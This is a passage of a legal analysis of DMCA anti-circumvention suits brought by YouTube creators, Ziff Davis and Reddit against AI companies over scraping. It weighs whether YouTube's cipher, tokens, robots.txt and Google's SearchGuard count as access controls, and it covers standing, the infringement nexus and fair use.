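The RIAA answers that watching a stream differs from obtaining a file. Van der Sar (2025), in *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*, reports that the RIAA accuses Yout of confusing the right to watch with the right to download. DeMarchi accepted much the same distinction, and Gardner relies on it when he says viewers never reach the underlying file.

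But this argument would turn almost any copy control into an access control. Every copy control keeps a user from obtaining a file or some other copy. If the file counts as a separate thing to access, the no-save setting on the film-maker's free site, in the earlier example, controls access. Congress chose not to forbid people from getting past copy controls, and this reading would forbid it in almost every case.

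Saylor's reasoning avoids the problem because it does not separate the file from the stream. If every playback has to pass through the cipher, the cipher controls access to the video itself, including for people who only want to watch. That makes the cipher an access control for the same reason DVD encryption is one, even though it also hinders copying. The no-save setting would still be a copy control because the film plays whether or not the setting is on.

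Gardner would do better to adopt this argument than to keep insisting that the public has no access to the file. He would have to allege, as other plaintiffs already have, that YouTube's player goes through the cipher whenever it plays a video.

### Whether download tools get past the cipher

Saylor's reasoning makes it easier to show that YouTube has an access control, but it may make circumvention harder to prove. If YouTube sends every browser the code for computing the signature, and a download tool runs that code and sends back the same signature, the tool has arguably passed the access control in the normal way. A defendant could compare this to using someone else's valid password, which courts have repeatedly held is not circumvention.

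Yout made this argument, and Underhill rejected it because he thought Yout had altered the information YouTube supplied. If he misread the range of numbers, his reasoning may not apply to other tools, or even to Yout. Saylor left open whether youtube-dl and yt-dlp circumvent the cipher.

The plaintiffs' best response comes from the VidAngel case. VidAngel argued that it had been given the key to the discs, but the Ninth Circuit said that only authorised players had the keys. Creators can similarly argue that YouTube provides its code so that its own player can stream videos, and that yt-dlp is not an authorised player. The comparison is imperfect because DVD studios licensed their keys to manufacturers, whereas Yout alleged that YouTube sends its code to any browser that requests it. A court would have to decide whether YouTube's preference for its own player is part of the access control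 or only a rule about who may use the code.

This may be a better argument for Runway than the one about copying. A judge could accept that the cipher controls access and still rule for Runway if its software answered YouTube's server just as a browser would. The argument would not defeat the claim about blocked IP addresses, because Runway's alleged proxies gave YouTube different information from an ordinary viewer's connection.

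### Commentary, reaction videos and the open web

Critics worry most about how these rulings affect people who use short clips. A reviewer who downloads a clip to criticise it may have a strong fair use defence to infringement. But if the download violates section 1201 and fair use is no defence to circumvention, the reviewer is still liable. The DMCA's statutory damages for forty downloads would be between $8,000 and $100,000, even if every finished video was lawful. TechSpot warns that Cordova could have "massive legal ramifications" for people who make a living from reaction videos.

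Cory Doctorow argues in *End of the line for video essays* (mostlysignssomeportents, 2026) that section 1201 lets a business turn conduct it dislikes into a felony. This is partly true, but the criminal penalties apply only to people who violate the section wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A reaction channel that earns advertising money might meet the second condition, but a civil claim from a rival creator, as in Cordova, would be a more immediate risk.

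Commentators have some ways to avoid liability. A screen recording may be good enough for a clip in the corner of a reaction video. The Librarian of Congress has also exempted some circumvention for short clips used in criticism or comment, but the exemption for online video makers covers only noncommercial videos. Many commentary channels carry advertisements, so they would have to rely on screen recording, get permission or risk liability.

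The comparison with video recorders is less useful to them. Techdirt's *There Are All Sorts Of Problems With Ruling That YouTube Ripping Tool* (2022) argues that download tools should be as plainly legal as home video recorders, which the Supreme Court protected because they had many lawful uses. Underhill dismissed the comparison because the Supreme Court case was about infringement. Under section 1201, which Congress passed later, a tool can be unlawful even if many of its users have good reasons to copy.

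Most modern websites use encryption, temporary addresses, rotating tokens and limits on how fast visitors can make requests. McCarthy worries that if each of these counts as an access control, a website could use federal law to forbid almost any automated collection of public material. That could affect researchers and search engines too, since they collect public material in much the same way as AI companies. He wants courts to find a limiting principle, and he faults DeMarchi for ignoring two appeals court decisions, *Chamberlain* and *Storage Technology*, that tried to supply one.

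In *Chamberlain*, a dispute over garage-door openers, the Federal Circuit required a connection between the circumvention and copyright infringement. McCarthy's criticism of DeMarchi is a little unfair on this point, because the Ninth Circuit had rejected that requirement in the World of Warcraft case and DeMarchi had to follow that ruling. McCarthy acknowledges that appeals courts are split, but argues that even judges who reject the requirement should look for some limit.

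Under *Lexmark*, a measure does not control access if people can readily reach the work another way. The password cases set another limit on section 1201. Judges have also rejected some claims. Masnick and Dark Helmet report in *dmca 1201* that in July 2026 a judge dismissed Google's own section 1201 suit over scraped search results, although Google may refile it. So the law is narrower than McCarthy fears, but none of these limits distinguishes a critic who downloads one clip from a company that downloads 100,000 videos. Requiring a nexus to infringement would come closer, because it would make the purpose of the download relevant. That requirement might not protect Runway, because a court could find that copying videos to train a model is infringement.

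### The technical evidence that would decide the question

An expert would first need to establish whether YouTube's player must process the cipher to play a video in ordinary use. The expert could record the traffic between a browser and YouTube's servers, then test whether the video still plays without the transformed signature. If it does, the cipher does not control access to the stream. If the server sends nothing, Saylor's inference was right and the copy-control argument becomes much weaker.

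The expert should also check whether YouTube sent the same videos to some players without a cipher, since they play on phones, televisions and other websites as well as on YouTube's own pages. If it did, a defendant could rely on *Lexmark* to argue that the cipher did not control access. Much would depend on whether an ordinary person could readily use the unprotected route, or whether only a programmer would find it.

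It would also help to know how the data a viewer receives differs from the data a downloader saves. If both get the same data from the same address, the claim that they have access to different things looks weak, and the difference is that the downloader keeps the data. Underhill considered it significant that the manual method in Yout's complaint produced separate picture and sound files, which Yout's software then joined. But joining two files after receiving them does not bypass an access control. The separate files would matter only if YouTube also stored a complete version behind some further protection.

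The source code of the download tool is the most important evidence on circumvention. An expert could see from it whether the tool runs YouTube's own program, imitates it, or obtains the video in a way that avoids the cipher. The plaintiffs need the version that Runway's crawler used. The public code of yt-dlp may not be enough, because Runway might have modified it or written something else.

They also need evidence from the period when Runway allegedly downloaded the videos. YouTube changes the cipher, and Runway released Gen-3 in June 2024, so a test on today's site might not show how the system worked then. Google may have kept old versions of its player code and server software. If it has not, the experts will have to reconstruct the system from archived web pages and the revision history of download tools, which developers had to update when YouTube's player changed.

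## The creators' suits against Snap, ByteDance, Apple and Amazon

Gardner sued Runway three months into a wave of very similar suits. On 26 November 2025 Ted Entertainment, the golf presenter Matt Fisher (of the channel MrShortGame Golf) and another golf channel, Golfholics, sued the chip maker Nvidia in northern California. They accused it of getting past YouTube's protections to download videos and train AI on them. By early April 2026 they had also sued Meta, ByteDance, Snap, OpenAI, Apple and Amazon, according to The Next Web's *YouTubers sue Amazon for allegedly scraping their videos to train Nova Reel* (2026).

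Between August and October 2026, three federal judges in California refused to dismiss the suits against Snap, ByteDance and Apple. Besides the dispute over access controls, these suits involve other issues that Gardner will face. He will have to show that downloading a free video harms the person who made it, and that Runway took some of his videos. If somebody else downloaded them, he will also have to show why Runway is responsible.

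### The plaintiffs and the datasets

Ethan and Hila Klein own Ted Entertainment, which has published more than 5,800 videos with over 4 billion views, according to GeekWire. Çıtak (2026) reports in *YouTubers sue Snap for allegedly scraping videos to train AI models* that the three plaintiffs' channels have 6.2 million subscribers between them. A large collection of YouTube videos is more likely to include some of theirs because they are popular, though popularity gives them no legal advantage.

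Other creators have filed similar suits. Nicole Chmura sued Snap, and a plaintiff named Youngblood sued Meta and Nvidia but dropped the Nvidia suit, according to *Nicole Chmura, YouTube creators, sues Snap for DMCA violation* (2026) on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The blog counted Ted Entertainment's January suit against Snap as the 75th US copyright suit against an AI company and Gardner's, filed a month later, as the 84th.

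*Ted Entertainment sues Snap for DMCA anti-circumvention violation for YouTube videos* (2026), from the same blog, describes the allegations against Snap as similar to those against ByteDance, Meta and Nvidia. Chmura sued Snap the same day Ace Cam sued Runway, which may explain the stray reference to Snapchat in Ace Cam's complaint.

The four suits in the table below rely on research datasets, whereas Gardner relies mainly on a leak. The datasets list the web addresses of YouTube videos but do not contain the video files, so a company that wants to train on the videos has to get the files separately. The creators allege that the companies did this by circumventing YouTube's protections.

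| Defendant | Court and judge | Model or feature | Datasets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snap | Los Angeles, Birotte | Imagine Lens | HD-VILA-100M, Panda-70M | Not dismissed, 19 August 2026 |
| ByteDance | San Francisco, Corley | MagicVideo | Probably HD-VILA-100M | Not dismissed, 2 October 2026 |
| Apple | San Francisco, Seeborg | "Apple AI Video" | Panda-70M | Not dismissed, 9 October 2026 |
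| Amazon | Seattle, Whitehead | Nova Reel | HD-VILA-100M, HD-VG-130M | No sign of a ruling |

The ByteDance entry is an inference from the company's use of HD-VILA-100M in its own research.

### Snap

Ted Entertainment sued Snap on 23 January 2026, alleging that the company scraped millions of videos to train its AI. Çıtak reports that the resulting models allegedly power features such as Imagine Lens in the Snapchat app. ClassAction.org's *Content Creators Claim Snap Wrongfully 'Scrapes' Content From YouTube to Train AI* identifies the datasets as HD-VILA-100M and Panda-70M. Chmura's complaint followed on 18 February with a single claim under section 1201(a).

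Judge André Birotte Jr. combined the two suits and appointed Tom Kherkher and William Edelman as interim co-lead counsel, Chat GPT Is Eating the World reports. Kherkher has the same role in the consolidated New York case against Runway. A calendar from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2026) lists Snap's motion against the consolidated complaint for hearing on 17 July. Birotte's ruling therefore almost certainly covers both suits, although MediaPost, which covers the advertising industry, describes it as a ruling in Ted Entertainment's case.

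Snap probably argued that YouTube's protections control copying, not access. Chat GPT Is Eating the World calls this the common defence in suits over YouTube videos (*Apple, now represented by Dale Cendali, asks court to dismiss DMCA claim*, 2026). If Snap did argue it, Birotte must have found the creators' claim that the protections control access plausible.

The creators also accuse Snap of ignoring licence terms that reserved the datasets for academic use. This allegation does little to support a section 1201 claim, because the researchers who compiled the datasets set those terms. Breaking them is a matter between Snap and the researchers and does not involve getting past any protection on YouTube. The allegation may help the creators show that Snap knew it was using the material in a way that others had not permitted.

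Birotte's decision is the most useful of the three for Gardner, because Birotte sits in the Los Angeles court where Gardner filed. It would not bind Judge Gee, but she would apply the same Ninth Circuit precedents to the same kind of claim. If Gardner's case has moved to New York, the decision carries less weight.

### ByteDance and the question of harm

The creators accuse ByteDance, TikTok's owner, of scraping YouTube to train models such as MagicVideo, which makes videos from text and images. In its first motion to dismiss, filed in April, ByteDance (2026) argued that the creators lacked standing (the right to bring their claim in court) under both the Constitution and the DMCA.

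Constitutional standing requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Congress cannot waive this requirement. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that people whose reports had gone to other businesses could seek damages, but that an error that never left the agency's files had not concretely harmed anyone. Creators therefore have to show more than a violation of section 1201, and section 1203 separately requires an injury.

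The harm is not obvious when a company downloads a free video. The video stays on YouTube, the creator still owns it and viewers can still watch it. The creator earns no advertising revenue from a crawler's download, but the company is very unlikely to have watched the advertisements on millions of videos otherwise.

A lost licence fee is a better example of harm, but as with Gardner's unfair competition claim, a creator would eventually need evidence that companies pay for videos like theirs. Claiming a lost fee also draws attention to the copying, and a defendant may reply that it owed no fee if the copying was fair use.

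The creators could instead argue that bypassing YouTube's access controls is itself the harm, since a person can suffer a trespass without losing any money. The House committee's comparison of circumvention to breaking into a locked room to get a book partly supports them, but here YouTube owns the room and the creator owns only the book. Still, the permission that matters under the statute is the *copyright owner's*, even when someone else operates the access controls.

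According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, the creators amended their complaint and ByteDance moved to dismiss again on similar grounds. ByteDance's reply brief gives the hearing date as 24 September, and Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled eight days later. Law360 reports that she found the creators had plausibly alleged that they were harmed and that ByteDance had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections. MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) also covers the decision.

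Her finding removes an argument that could have ended every one of these suits, because nearly all of the videos are free to watch. But it concerns only allegations, and if ByteDance later asks for judgment on the evidence, the creators will have to produce proof of injury. A plaintiff seeking statutory damages does not have to prove the size of a loss, but must still prove that the violation caused an injury.

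### Apple

Apple argued that because any member of the public could see the videos, measures against unauthorised downloading did not control access to them. MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Lawsuit Filed by Three YouTube Channels* (2026) quotes its lawyers: "No password. No payment. No lock. No key." Apple also argued that YouTube's terms of service allowed it to access the videos.

The creators' allegations make this slogan less convincing. According to ClaimDepot's *Class action alleges Apple secretly scraped and trained its AI*, the creators accuse Apple of spreading its requests across several machines to avoid triggering CAPTCHA tests, and of replicating the tokens YouTube uses to verify where a request comes from. If YouTube sends a video only in response to a valid token, the tokens work much like keys, which Apple's software allegedly made for itself.

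This allegation is stronger than one about changing internet addresses to avoid a ban, because a visitor who presents an imitation token gives the server false information to get the file. Apple could still reply, as Yout did, that its software only did what a browser does.

Apple can use the terms of service to show that it was allowed to view the videos, but they do not show that it was allowed to bypass a technological measure to obtain the files. In the Snap, ByteDance and Apple suits, the parties dispute whether the company had permission to bypass such a measure.

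Apple's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss or Strike* (2026), filed on 1 July, asked the court to dismiss the case or, failing that, to strike the parts of the complaint that sought relief tied to copyright infringement. The fallback request made sense because a plaintiff who sues only over circumvention should not receive a remedy for infringement without proving it. The creators then amended their complaint, and Apple's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed on 28 July, asked only for dismissal, probably because the creators had removed those passages.

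Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026) followed in August. MediaPost reports that Chief Judge Richard Seeborg ruled for the creators on 9 October. Chat GPT Is Eating the World calls his opinion consistent with two other recent decisions in Ted Entertainment's suits, presumably the Snap and ByteDance rulings. There is no sign that any of the three judges dismissed part of the creators' claim.

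### Tying a creator's videos to a company

The creators suing Apple know how many of their videos are in Panda-70M. AppleInsider's *Apple may have scraped YouTube videos without permission for AI training* lists 438 from Ted Entertainment, 62 from Golfholics and 8 from MrShortGame Golf. Fisher's eight MrShortGame Golf videos are enough for him to sue, since one unlawful download would violate section 1201.

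Ted Entertainment's figure is low for such a large publisher, at about one in thirteen of the videos it now has on YouTube, though some of those are probably newer than the dataset. Even a prolific creator therefore cannot assume that a dataset of YouTube videos includes a particular video, and the owner of a small channel may find none of their videos there.

Finding a video in a dataset does not show that the company used it. In Apple's case, the creators have a paper in which Apple researchers disclosed that they had trained a model on Panda-70M. This is strong public evidence because the disclosure came from Apple's side. Apple could still argue that its researchers used only part of the dataset, since owners may have deleted some of the listed videos or made them private before Apple tried to download them.

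The creators' evidence against Apple consists of a count of their videos in the dataset, the paper, and an inference that Apple downloaded the files from YouTube. At this stage, they need to make each step plausible. To win damages, they would have to prove that Apple circumvented a protection to obtain at least one of their 508 listed videos. Download logs would be the best evidence of that.

### When somebody else did the downloading

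Section 1201(a)(1)(A) gives creators little recourse against a company that only received files from someone else. If a university downloaded the videos on a list and passed them to an AI company, the creators would have to show that the university acted on the company's behalf or bring another claim, such as infringement.

The form of the datasets makes this defence harder to use. daily.dev's *YouTubers sue Amazon for allegedly scraping their videos to train Nova Reel*, a short summary of the Amazon suit, describes the two datasets in that case as collections of YouTube addresses, which Amazon allegedly used to download the videos. A company that trained on such a collection must have obtained the videos separately. The most obvious way is to download them from YouTube, but the company might have received copies from a partner or another research group that had already downloaded them.

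Snap is in a more awkward position than the other companies because its own researchers helped create Panda-70M. They built it by cutting videos from HD-VILA-100M into clips and captioning each clip, which would have required the video files. Apple could say that it only used a list Snap had published, but that would not explain how Apple got the footage.

Corley's reported finding concerns circumvention by ByteDance itself, so it does not establish that a company is liable for merely receiving files. The Snap and Apple rulings do not appear to either. A company with a credible outside source for its files could therefore still win after discovery.

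### Amazon's argument that the link is guesswork

The creators sued Amazon in Seattle in April 2026 over Nova Reel, a model that makes short videos from text and images. Amazon sells it through its cloud service Bedrock. The creators accuse Amazon of using virtual machines and rotating internet addresses to avoid being blocked, much as Ace Cam and Businessing accuse Runway.

Amazon's main reply in June was that the creators had not linked Nova Reel to the datasets they named, which made their allegations "entirely speculative" (Varona, 2026, *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*). The creators could point to a published paper in their case against Apple. If they have nothing comparable for Nova Reel, they are asking the court to infer that Amazon used the datasets from their availability and the large amount of video needed to build a video model.

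That inference is reasonable as a guess, but it would apply equally to almost any company with a video model. A court that accepted it would let creators demand internal records from all of them. Amazon could also have licensed or filmed its footage, and a complaint should give some reason to think it did neither.

On the other hand, a strict rule would encourage companies to keep their training data secret. Apple's researchers described their training data openly, as scientists normally do, and their paper became evidence against the company. If Amazon could end its case because it had published nothing, companies' lawyers would advise them to stop publishing. Judges often allow for this by expecting less detail about facts that only the defendant knows. The creators would still need something specific to Amazon, such as a former employee's account, a job advertisement or evidence that its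 researchers had worked with the datasets.

The creators amended this complaint too. Amazon (2026) then filed a new motion, in which it also disputes that YouTube's measures control access. The motion was due to be ready for Judge Jamal Whitehead's decision on 25 August, but he does not appear to have ruled. The California decisions could help the creators on access control but are less helpful on the missing link. Seeborg had Apple's own paper to consider, so his ruling does not show that he would have accepted a complaint without such a paper.

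### Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI

There is also no sign of a ruling on a motion to dismiss in Ted Entertainment's suits against Nvidia, Meta or OpenAI. The Nvidia suit is the oldest of the seven, and its evidence is the most like Gardner's. The creators accuse Nvidia of scraping YouTube to train its Cosmos model, and rely on internal messages that 404 Media published in August 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI* (2025).

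The case is before Judge Davila, who dismissed Millette's state claims. Law360's *Ted Entertainment, Inc. et al v. Nvidia Corporation* shows that Nvidia moved to dismiss on 23 February 2026, the day Gardner sued Runway. NVIDIA (2026) argued that YouTube's terms of service are not access controls and that violating them is not circumvention. Runway could make the same argument against Gardner's complaint.

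Nvidia also argued that avoiding programs that monitor downloads is not circumvention of an access control. This could matter a great deal in the Runway cases, where the best evidence of evasion concerns proxies. A downloader who avoids a program that only watches for heavy traffic has not bypassed a block, but the argument is weaker once YouTube has blocked an address, because the downloader must then change something about its request to get the video. If Davila accepts Nvidia's argument, Runway could cite the ruling against the claim about proxies, though the creators could still rely on the rolling cipher.

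The parties in the OpenAI case were still filing briefs before Judge Freeman in San Jose in late August, going by the date on Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). Youngblood withdrew the other suit against Nvidia before any judge had ruled on the merits of the claim.

### How Gardner's complaint compares

Gardner filed only one version of his complaint before these rulings. Birotte ruled on a consolidated complaint, and Corley and Seeborg ruled on amended ones. The New York court that refused to dismiss the suit against Runway was probably also considering a consolidated complaint. The creators' lawyers had time to see the companies' objections and respond to them, so their success isn't evidence that Gardner's complaint is good enough as filed.

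Gardner trails the other plaintiffs most in linking his claim to his own videos. Fisher could point to eight titles in Panda-70M, while Gardner names none of his. Corley found harm plausible for creators whose videos ByteDance had allegedly taken, so her ruling helps Gardner only if he can allege that Runway took his. Creators would also find it harder to tell whether they belong to Gardner's class, which covers anyone whose videos Runway extracted, because only Runway knows whose videos those were. According to ClaimDepot, the proposed class against Apple covers American creators whose videos Apple scraped through Panda-70M, so a creator can start by checking a public list.

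Gardner also describes YouTube's protections in much less detail than the complaint against Apple does, which covers tokens and CAPTCHA tests and how Apple allegedly got past each.

Gardner has better evidence than the other creators of who downloaded the videos. They have to infer from a list of addresses that Apple or Amazon fetched the files, whereas the former employee described Runway's own crawler doing it. Gardner can also answer a charge of guesswork better than the creators suing Amazon can, because the leaked spreadsheet carries the codename of the model he is suing over. The spreadsheet is specific to Runway, but it is weaker evidence than Apple's paper because it comes from an anonymous source and Runway has never confirmed it.

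If Gardner amended his complaint to fill these gaps and found one of his videos in the Gen-3 dataset, the complaint would be at least as strong on most points as the one against Apple. A Los Angeles judge would then have little reason to treat it differently from the complaint against Snap.

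## Two scraping cases about what counts as a lock

If Gardner does not amend his complaint, he will have to defend his allegation that YouTube's terms of service are a technological measure. Two rulings from federal judges in New York make that very difficult, although neither concerns video. In December 2025, Judge Stein refused to treat a written instruction to crawlers as an access control. In July 2026, Judge Engelmayer accepted that a filter against automated visitors could be an access control, even though it lets human visitors through. Engelmayer also had to consider whether section 1201 requires a connection to infringement, and Runway's chances of relying on fair use depend largely on the answer.

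### Why robots.txt is not a lock

Ziff Davis publishes more than 45 titles and brands, including CNET, Mashable and PCMag, mostly without a paywall. It used robots.txt files on its websites to tell OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, not to collect the sites' contents, and it accuses OpenAI of ignoring those files.

Stein dismissed the section 1201 claim for two reasons. First, an access control must require "information, or a process or a treatment" from whoever wants to reach the work, and a crawler needs none of these to get past robots.txt. The server sends the requested page whether or not the crawler has read the file. Second, Stein held that OpenAI had not circumvented anything, because it had only disregarded an instruction. Following an earlier New York decision, he required an act that "disables or voids" the measure, comparable to decrypting a file or hacking into a computer.

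Ziff Davis then tried to add more facts. According to the court's summary, which the lawyer Sookman quotes on his website, it alleged that reputable companies program their crawlers to obey robots.txt automatically, and that OpenAI had encouraged website owners to rely on it. It also alleged that when OpenAI's staff found that obeying the files hindered their work, they reconfigured GPTBot to bypass them. This was a better claim than the first one, because it described a crawler that would have obeyed the files if nobody had changed it. But a robots.txt file keeps a crawler out only if the crawler's maker chooses to obey it, and the court rejected the amendment as futile three days after the first ruling.

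A barrier, by contrast, works even on visitors who do not want to cooperate. A crawler can receive a page without opening the site's robots.txt file, but the creators say that a program requesting a YouTube video receives nothing unless it works out the rolling cipher.

Whether a measure is enforced matters more than its format. Ziff Davis cited an older Pennsylvania case about the Wayback Machine, which stores copies of old web pages. In that case, a robots.txt file did prevent a user from viewing an archived site. Stein distinguished the case for that reason, and noted that the court had warned against treating every robots.txt file as an access control.

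### YouTube's terms of service

YouTube's terms are even less like a barrier than robots.txt, which a crawler can read and act on. Runway's downloads would have worked the same way if its crawler never loaded the page that contains the terms.

Gardner could answer that a contract is binding, unlike robots.txt, which is only a request. But courts enforce a contract, usually after someone has broken it. Although the contract may give YouTube a claim for damages, it does not make a downloader supply anything before receiving the video.

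Gardner would do better to rely on whatever enforces YouTube's terms of service, such as the blocking that other creators describe of IP addresses that make many requests. That blocking could be a technological measure with or without the terms, which are not one themselves, even if every honest company obeys them.

More evidence is unlikely to help Gardner's argument about YouTube's terms. Judges have let claims about the rolling cipher proceed partly because they do not yet know how it works. But a judge can learn what the terms are without discovery, and so can reject this argument on the complaint alone.

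Stein's second reason could also hurt creators with stronger complaints. A downloader who switches internet addresses does not disable or void YouTube's blocking, which still works against everyone else. But the statute is broader than Stein's phrase, because it also covers avoiding or bypassing a measure. Engelmayer took allegations about proxies seriously in Reddit's case.

### How SearchGuard works

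Reddit sued SerpApi, Perplexity and two other companies in October 2025. Google shows short excerpts of Reddit posts in its search results under a licence. Reddit alleges that SerpApi sells a tool for collecting those results automatically, and that Perplexity uses it to find Reddit text for its AI-generated answers. According to Reddit (2025), Perplexity's citations to Reddit increased forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop.

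According to Signal Census' *Reddit v. SerpApi* (2026), Reddit also published a test post that only Google's crawler could see, and the post appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. This is good evidence of where Perplexity got the text. Gardner has no similar evidence for his videos, and he could not easily run such a test now on a model that Runway released in 2024.

SerpApi allegedly evaded SearchGuard, a filter run by Google. When a search request arrives, Google sends the visitor's browser a challenge, a small program that it must run and answer. An ordinary browser does this without the user noticing, but automated systems that send huge numbers of queries typically fail, and SearchGuard blocks them. It can also show a CAPTCHA test. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reports that SerpApi allegedly got past SearchGuard by making its queries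 look as if people had sent them and by passing a legitimately obtained authorisation to browsers that had never completed the challenge.

### Why Engelmayer treated the filter as an access control

SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard cannot control access to text that anyone can read by typing a search. Engelmayer disagreed. According to Loeb & Loeb, he compared the filter to a facial-recognition system on a house's door, which still locks out other visitors even though residents can enter freely.

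The comparison slightly favors Reddit, because residents are a small group chosen by the owner, whereas SearchGuard admits almost anyone. It blocks only automated searches, and a company could read the same results by paying people to type the searches. But the test under the statute is whether a visitor must go through a process to reach the work, not whether the measure keeps any particular person out. Running Google's program fits that description well.

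Whitford (2026), in *Reddit's US claims against Perplexity AI, scraper survive under DMCA reading*, calls Engelmayer's interpretation broad, but another judge took a similar view. Google had also sued SerpApi in northern California, where SerpApi told Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers that SearchGuard did not control access because the same material was available elsewhere on the web. She rejected that argument, as SerpApi (2026) acknowledges in a later brief, but dismissed Google's complaint for other reasons.

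These decisions help the creators who have described YouTube's defences against automated visitors. CAPTCHA tests and tokens are most like SearchGuard, because a visitor has to supply something before receiving the video. Blocking an IP address that sends many requests is less similar, since ordinary viewers don't have to supply anything, but it also separates automated traffic from people.

Gardner benefits less from Engelmayer's ruling. The judge dismissed Reddit's separate claim under section 1201(b), which covers tools for defeating copy controls, because SearchGuard does not restrict what people do with the text once they have it. Gardner's "streaming-only access", by contrast, seems to show anyone the whole video without letting them keep a copy, so on Engelmayer's reasoning it looks like a copy control.

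### Permission to install the lock

A measure counts as an access control only if it operates with the copyright owner's authority. Google's suit has so far failed on this requirement, because Google runs SearchGuard but other people own most of what appears in its search results. In July 2026 Gonzalez Rogers found that Google had not adequately alleged that those owners authorised SearchGuard. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that she dismissed an amended version in November and gave Google until the end of that month to try again.

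Reddit did better with the same filter. Engelmayer held that an owner must have broadly authorised measures that control access, but need not approve the particular measure. Reddit pointed to the rights its users grant it and to an agreement with Google that allegedly restricts use of the posts and requires protection against unauthorised access. *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing*, published by internetcases, suggests that companies should document such permissions clearly.

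Gardner is in a simpler position than Google because he says he owns his videos. He could allege that when he uploaded them, he authorised YouTube to keep automated downloaders out. The terms of service could support this allegation as evidence that creators and YouTube both expected YouTube to protect the videos.

Runway could reply with an argument that SerpApi made against Google. One of Google's content providers allegedly required Google to prevent downloads by third parties. SerpApi answered that downloading is copying, so a promise to prevent downloads does not authorise a control on access. The same argument could apply to Gardner, whose longest quotation from YouTube's terms is a ban on downloading. He should therefore also rely on the ban on automated access, which he mentions but does not connect to any permission he gave YouTube.

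### The maker and the user of a tool

Perplexity argued that it had only bought scraped data. According to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026), in January it objected to a "daisy chain" between itself and any alleged wrongdoing, and said the ban on circumvention does not make one company liable for another's acts. Reddit (2026) replied that Perplexity itself circumvented SearchGuard.

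Engelmayer let claims proceed against SerpApi under section 1201(a)(2), as the maker and seller of a circumvention tool, and against Perplexity under section 1201(a)(1)(A), as a user. He relied on allegations that Perplexity set the search parameters and ran the queries itself. Under this approach, a customer who operates a scraping tool can be liable even if another company built it.

If Runway used yt-dlp, as Ace Cam alleges, it would be in Perplexity's position, and it would not matter that other people wrote the program. If Runway wrote its own crawler, the plaintiffs could still sue it for using the crawler and might also accuse it of manufacturing a circumvention tool under section 1201(a)(2).

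Runway would have a better defence if a contractor downloaded the videos. The leaked spreadsheet suggests that Runway's staff chose the channels, which resembles setting the parameters of a search. But Engelmayer also relied on the fact that Perplexity ran the queries. If a contractor took Runway's list, used its own software and delivered the files, the plaintiffs would probably need evidence that Runway directed how the contractor obtained them.

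### The infringement nexus

All of this assumes that getting past an access control is unlawful whatever the person does afterwards. Some courts disagree and require a link between the circumvention and copyright infringement, known as an "infringement nexus".

The leading case for a nexus is *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004). Chamberlain sold garage-door openers whose remote controls sent a changing code, and Skylink sold a universal remote that could open the same doors. Chamberlain claimed its code controlled access to the copyrighted software inside the opener, and that Skylink was selling a tool to circumvent it. But homeowners had bought the openers and were entitled to use the software in them, so using Skylink's remote didn't infringe any copyright.

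The Federal Circuit, which mainly hears patent appeals, ruled for Skylink. It held that a plaintiff must show that the access infringes copyright or makes infringement easier. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a manufacturer could put a little software and a simple code into almost any product and use copyright law to ban rival accessories. The court also worried that copyright owners could add a lock to a work and thereby take away the public's right to make fair use of it.

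Reddit's dispute raises similar worries about competition. The counterclaims allege that Bing, DuckDuckGo and other search engines lost access to Reddit in July 2024, six months before Google introduced SearchGuard (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*). A website has more power over which companies can use public material if it can enforce its filters under section 1201 without showing infringement.

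The Ninth Circuit rejected the nexus requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold Glider, a program that played World of Warcraft automatically, and Blizzard, the game's maker, used software to detect such programs and keep them off its servers. The court held that players who used Glider broke their contract with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright. MDY was still liable under section 1201(a)(2), because Glider evaded the detection software, which controlled access to the live game.

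The court based this on a difference in wording. Section 1201(a) protects access to "a work", whereas section 1201(b) refers to measures that protect "a right of a copyright owner". The judges concluded that Congress had created a separate right to stop people from bypassing access controls. This is the more natural reading, since the ban on circumvention does not mention infringement. The Federal Circuit's reading produces better results in cases like the garage door dispute, where nobody wanted to copy anything.

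In Reddit's case, SerpApi (2026) argued that the claims lacked a link to copyright infringement. Engelmayer did not decide which of the two appeals courts was right about whether that link is required, because he found that Reddit's allegations would satisfy the requirement if there is one. He presumably meant the copying of Reddit posts, which he treated as the core of the unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims when he dismissed them as preempted.

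A judge could treat Runway the same way, since the creators allege that it copied whole videos. Creators with unregistered videos could make this argument too, because copying an unregistered video can still be infringement.

### Whether Runway could rely on fair use

The nexus matters most to Runway if its copying was fair use. Fair use is not infringement, so Runway could then argue that its downloads had no connection to any infringement. The table covers only the case where the creators prove that Runway circumvented an access control.

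| | Runway's copying was fair use | Runway's copying was infringement |
|---|---|---|
| Nexus required | Claim probably fails | Claim can succeed |
| No nexus required | Claim can succeed unless fair use is a separate defence | Claim can succeed |

If courts require a nexus, the creators will have to argue about fair use, which they hoped to avoid by suing under section 1201. They could say that Runway copied entire videos to build a commercial product that competes with the videos' creators. Runway would say that its models learn patterns and do not store the videos. A court might also judge the original downloads separately from the copies Runway made during training. If either was infringing and depended on the circumvention, the creators could probably establish a nexus.

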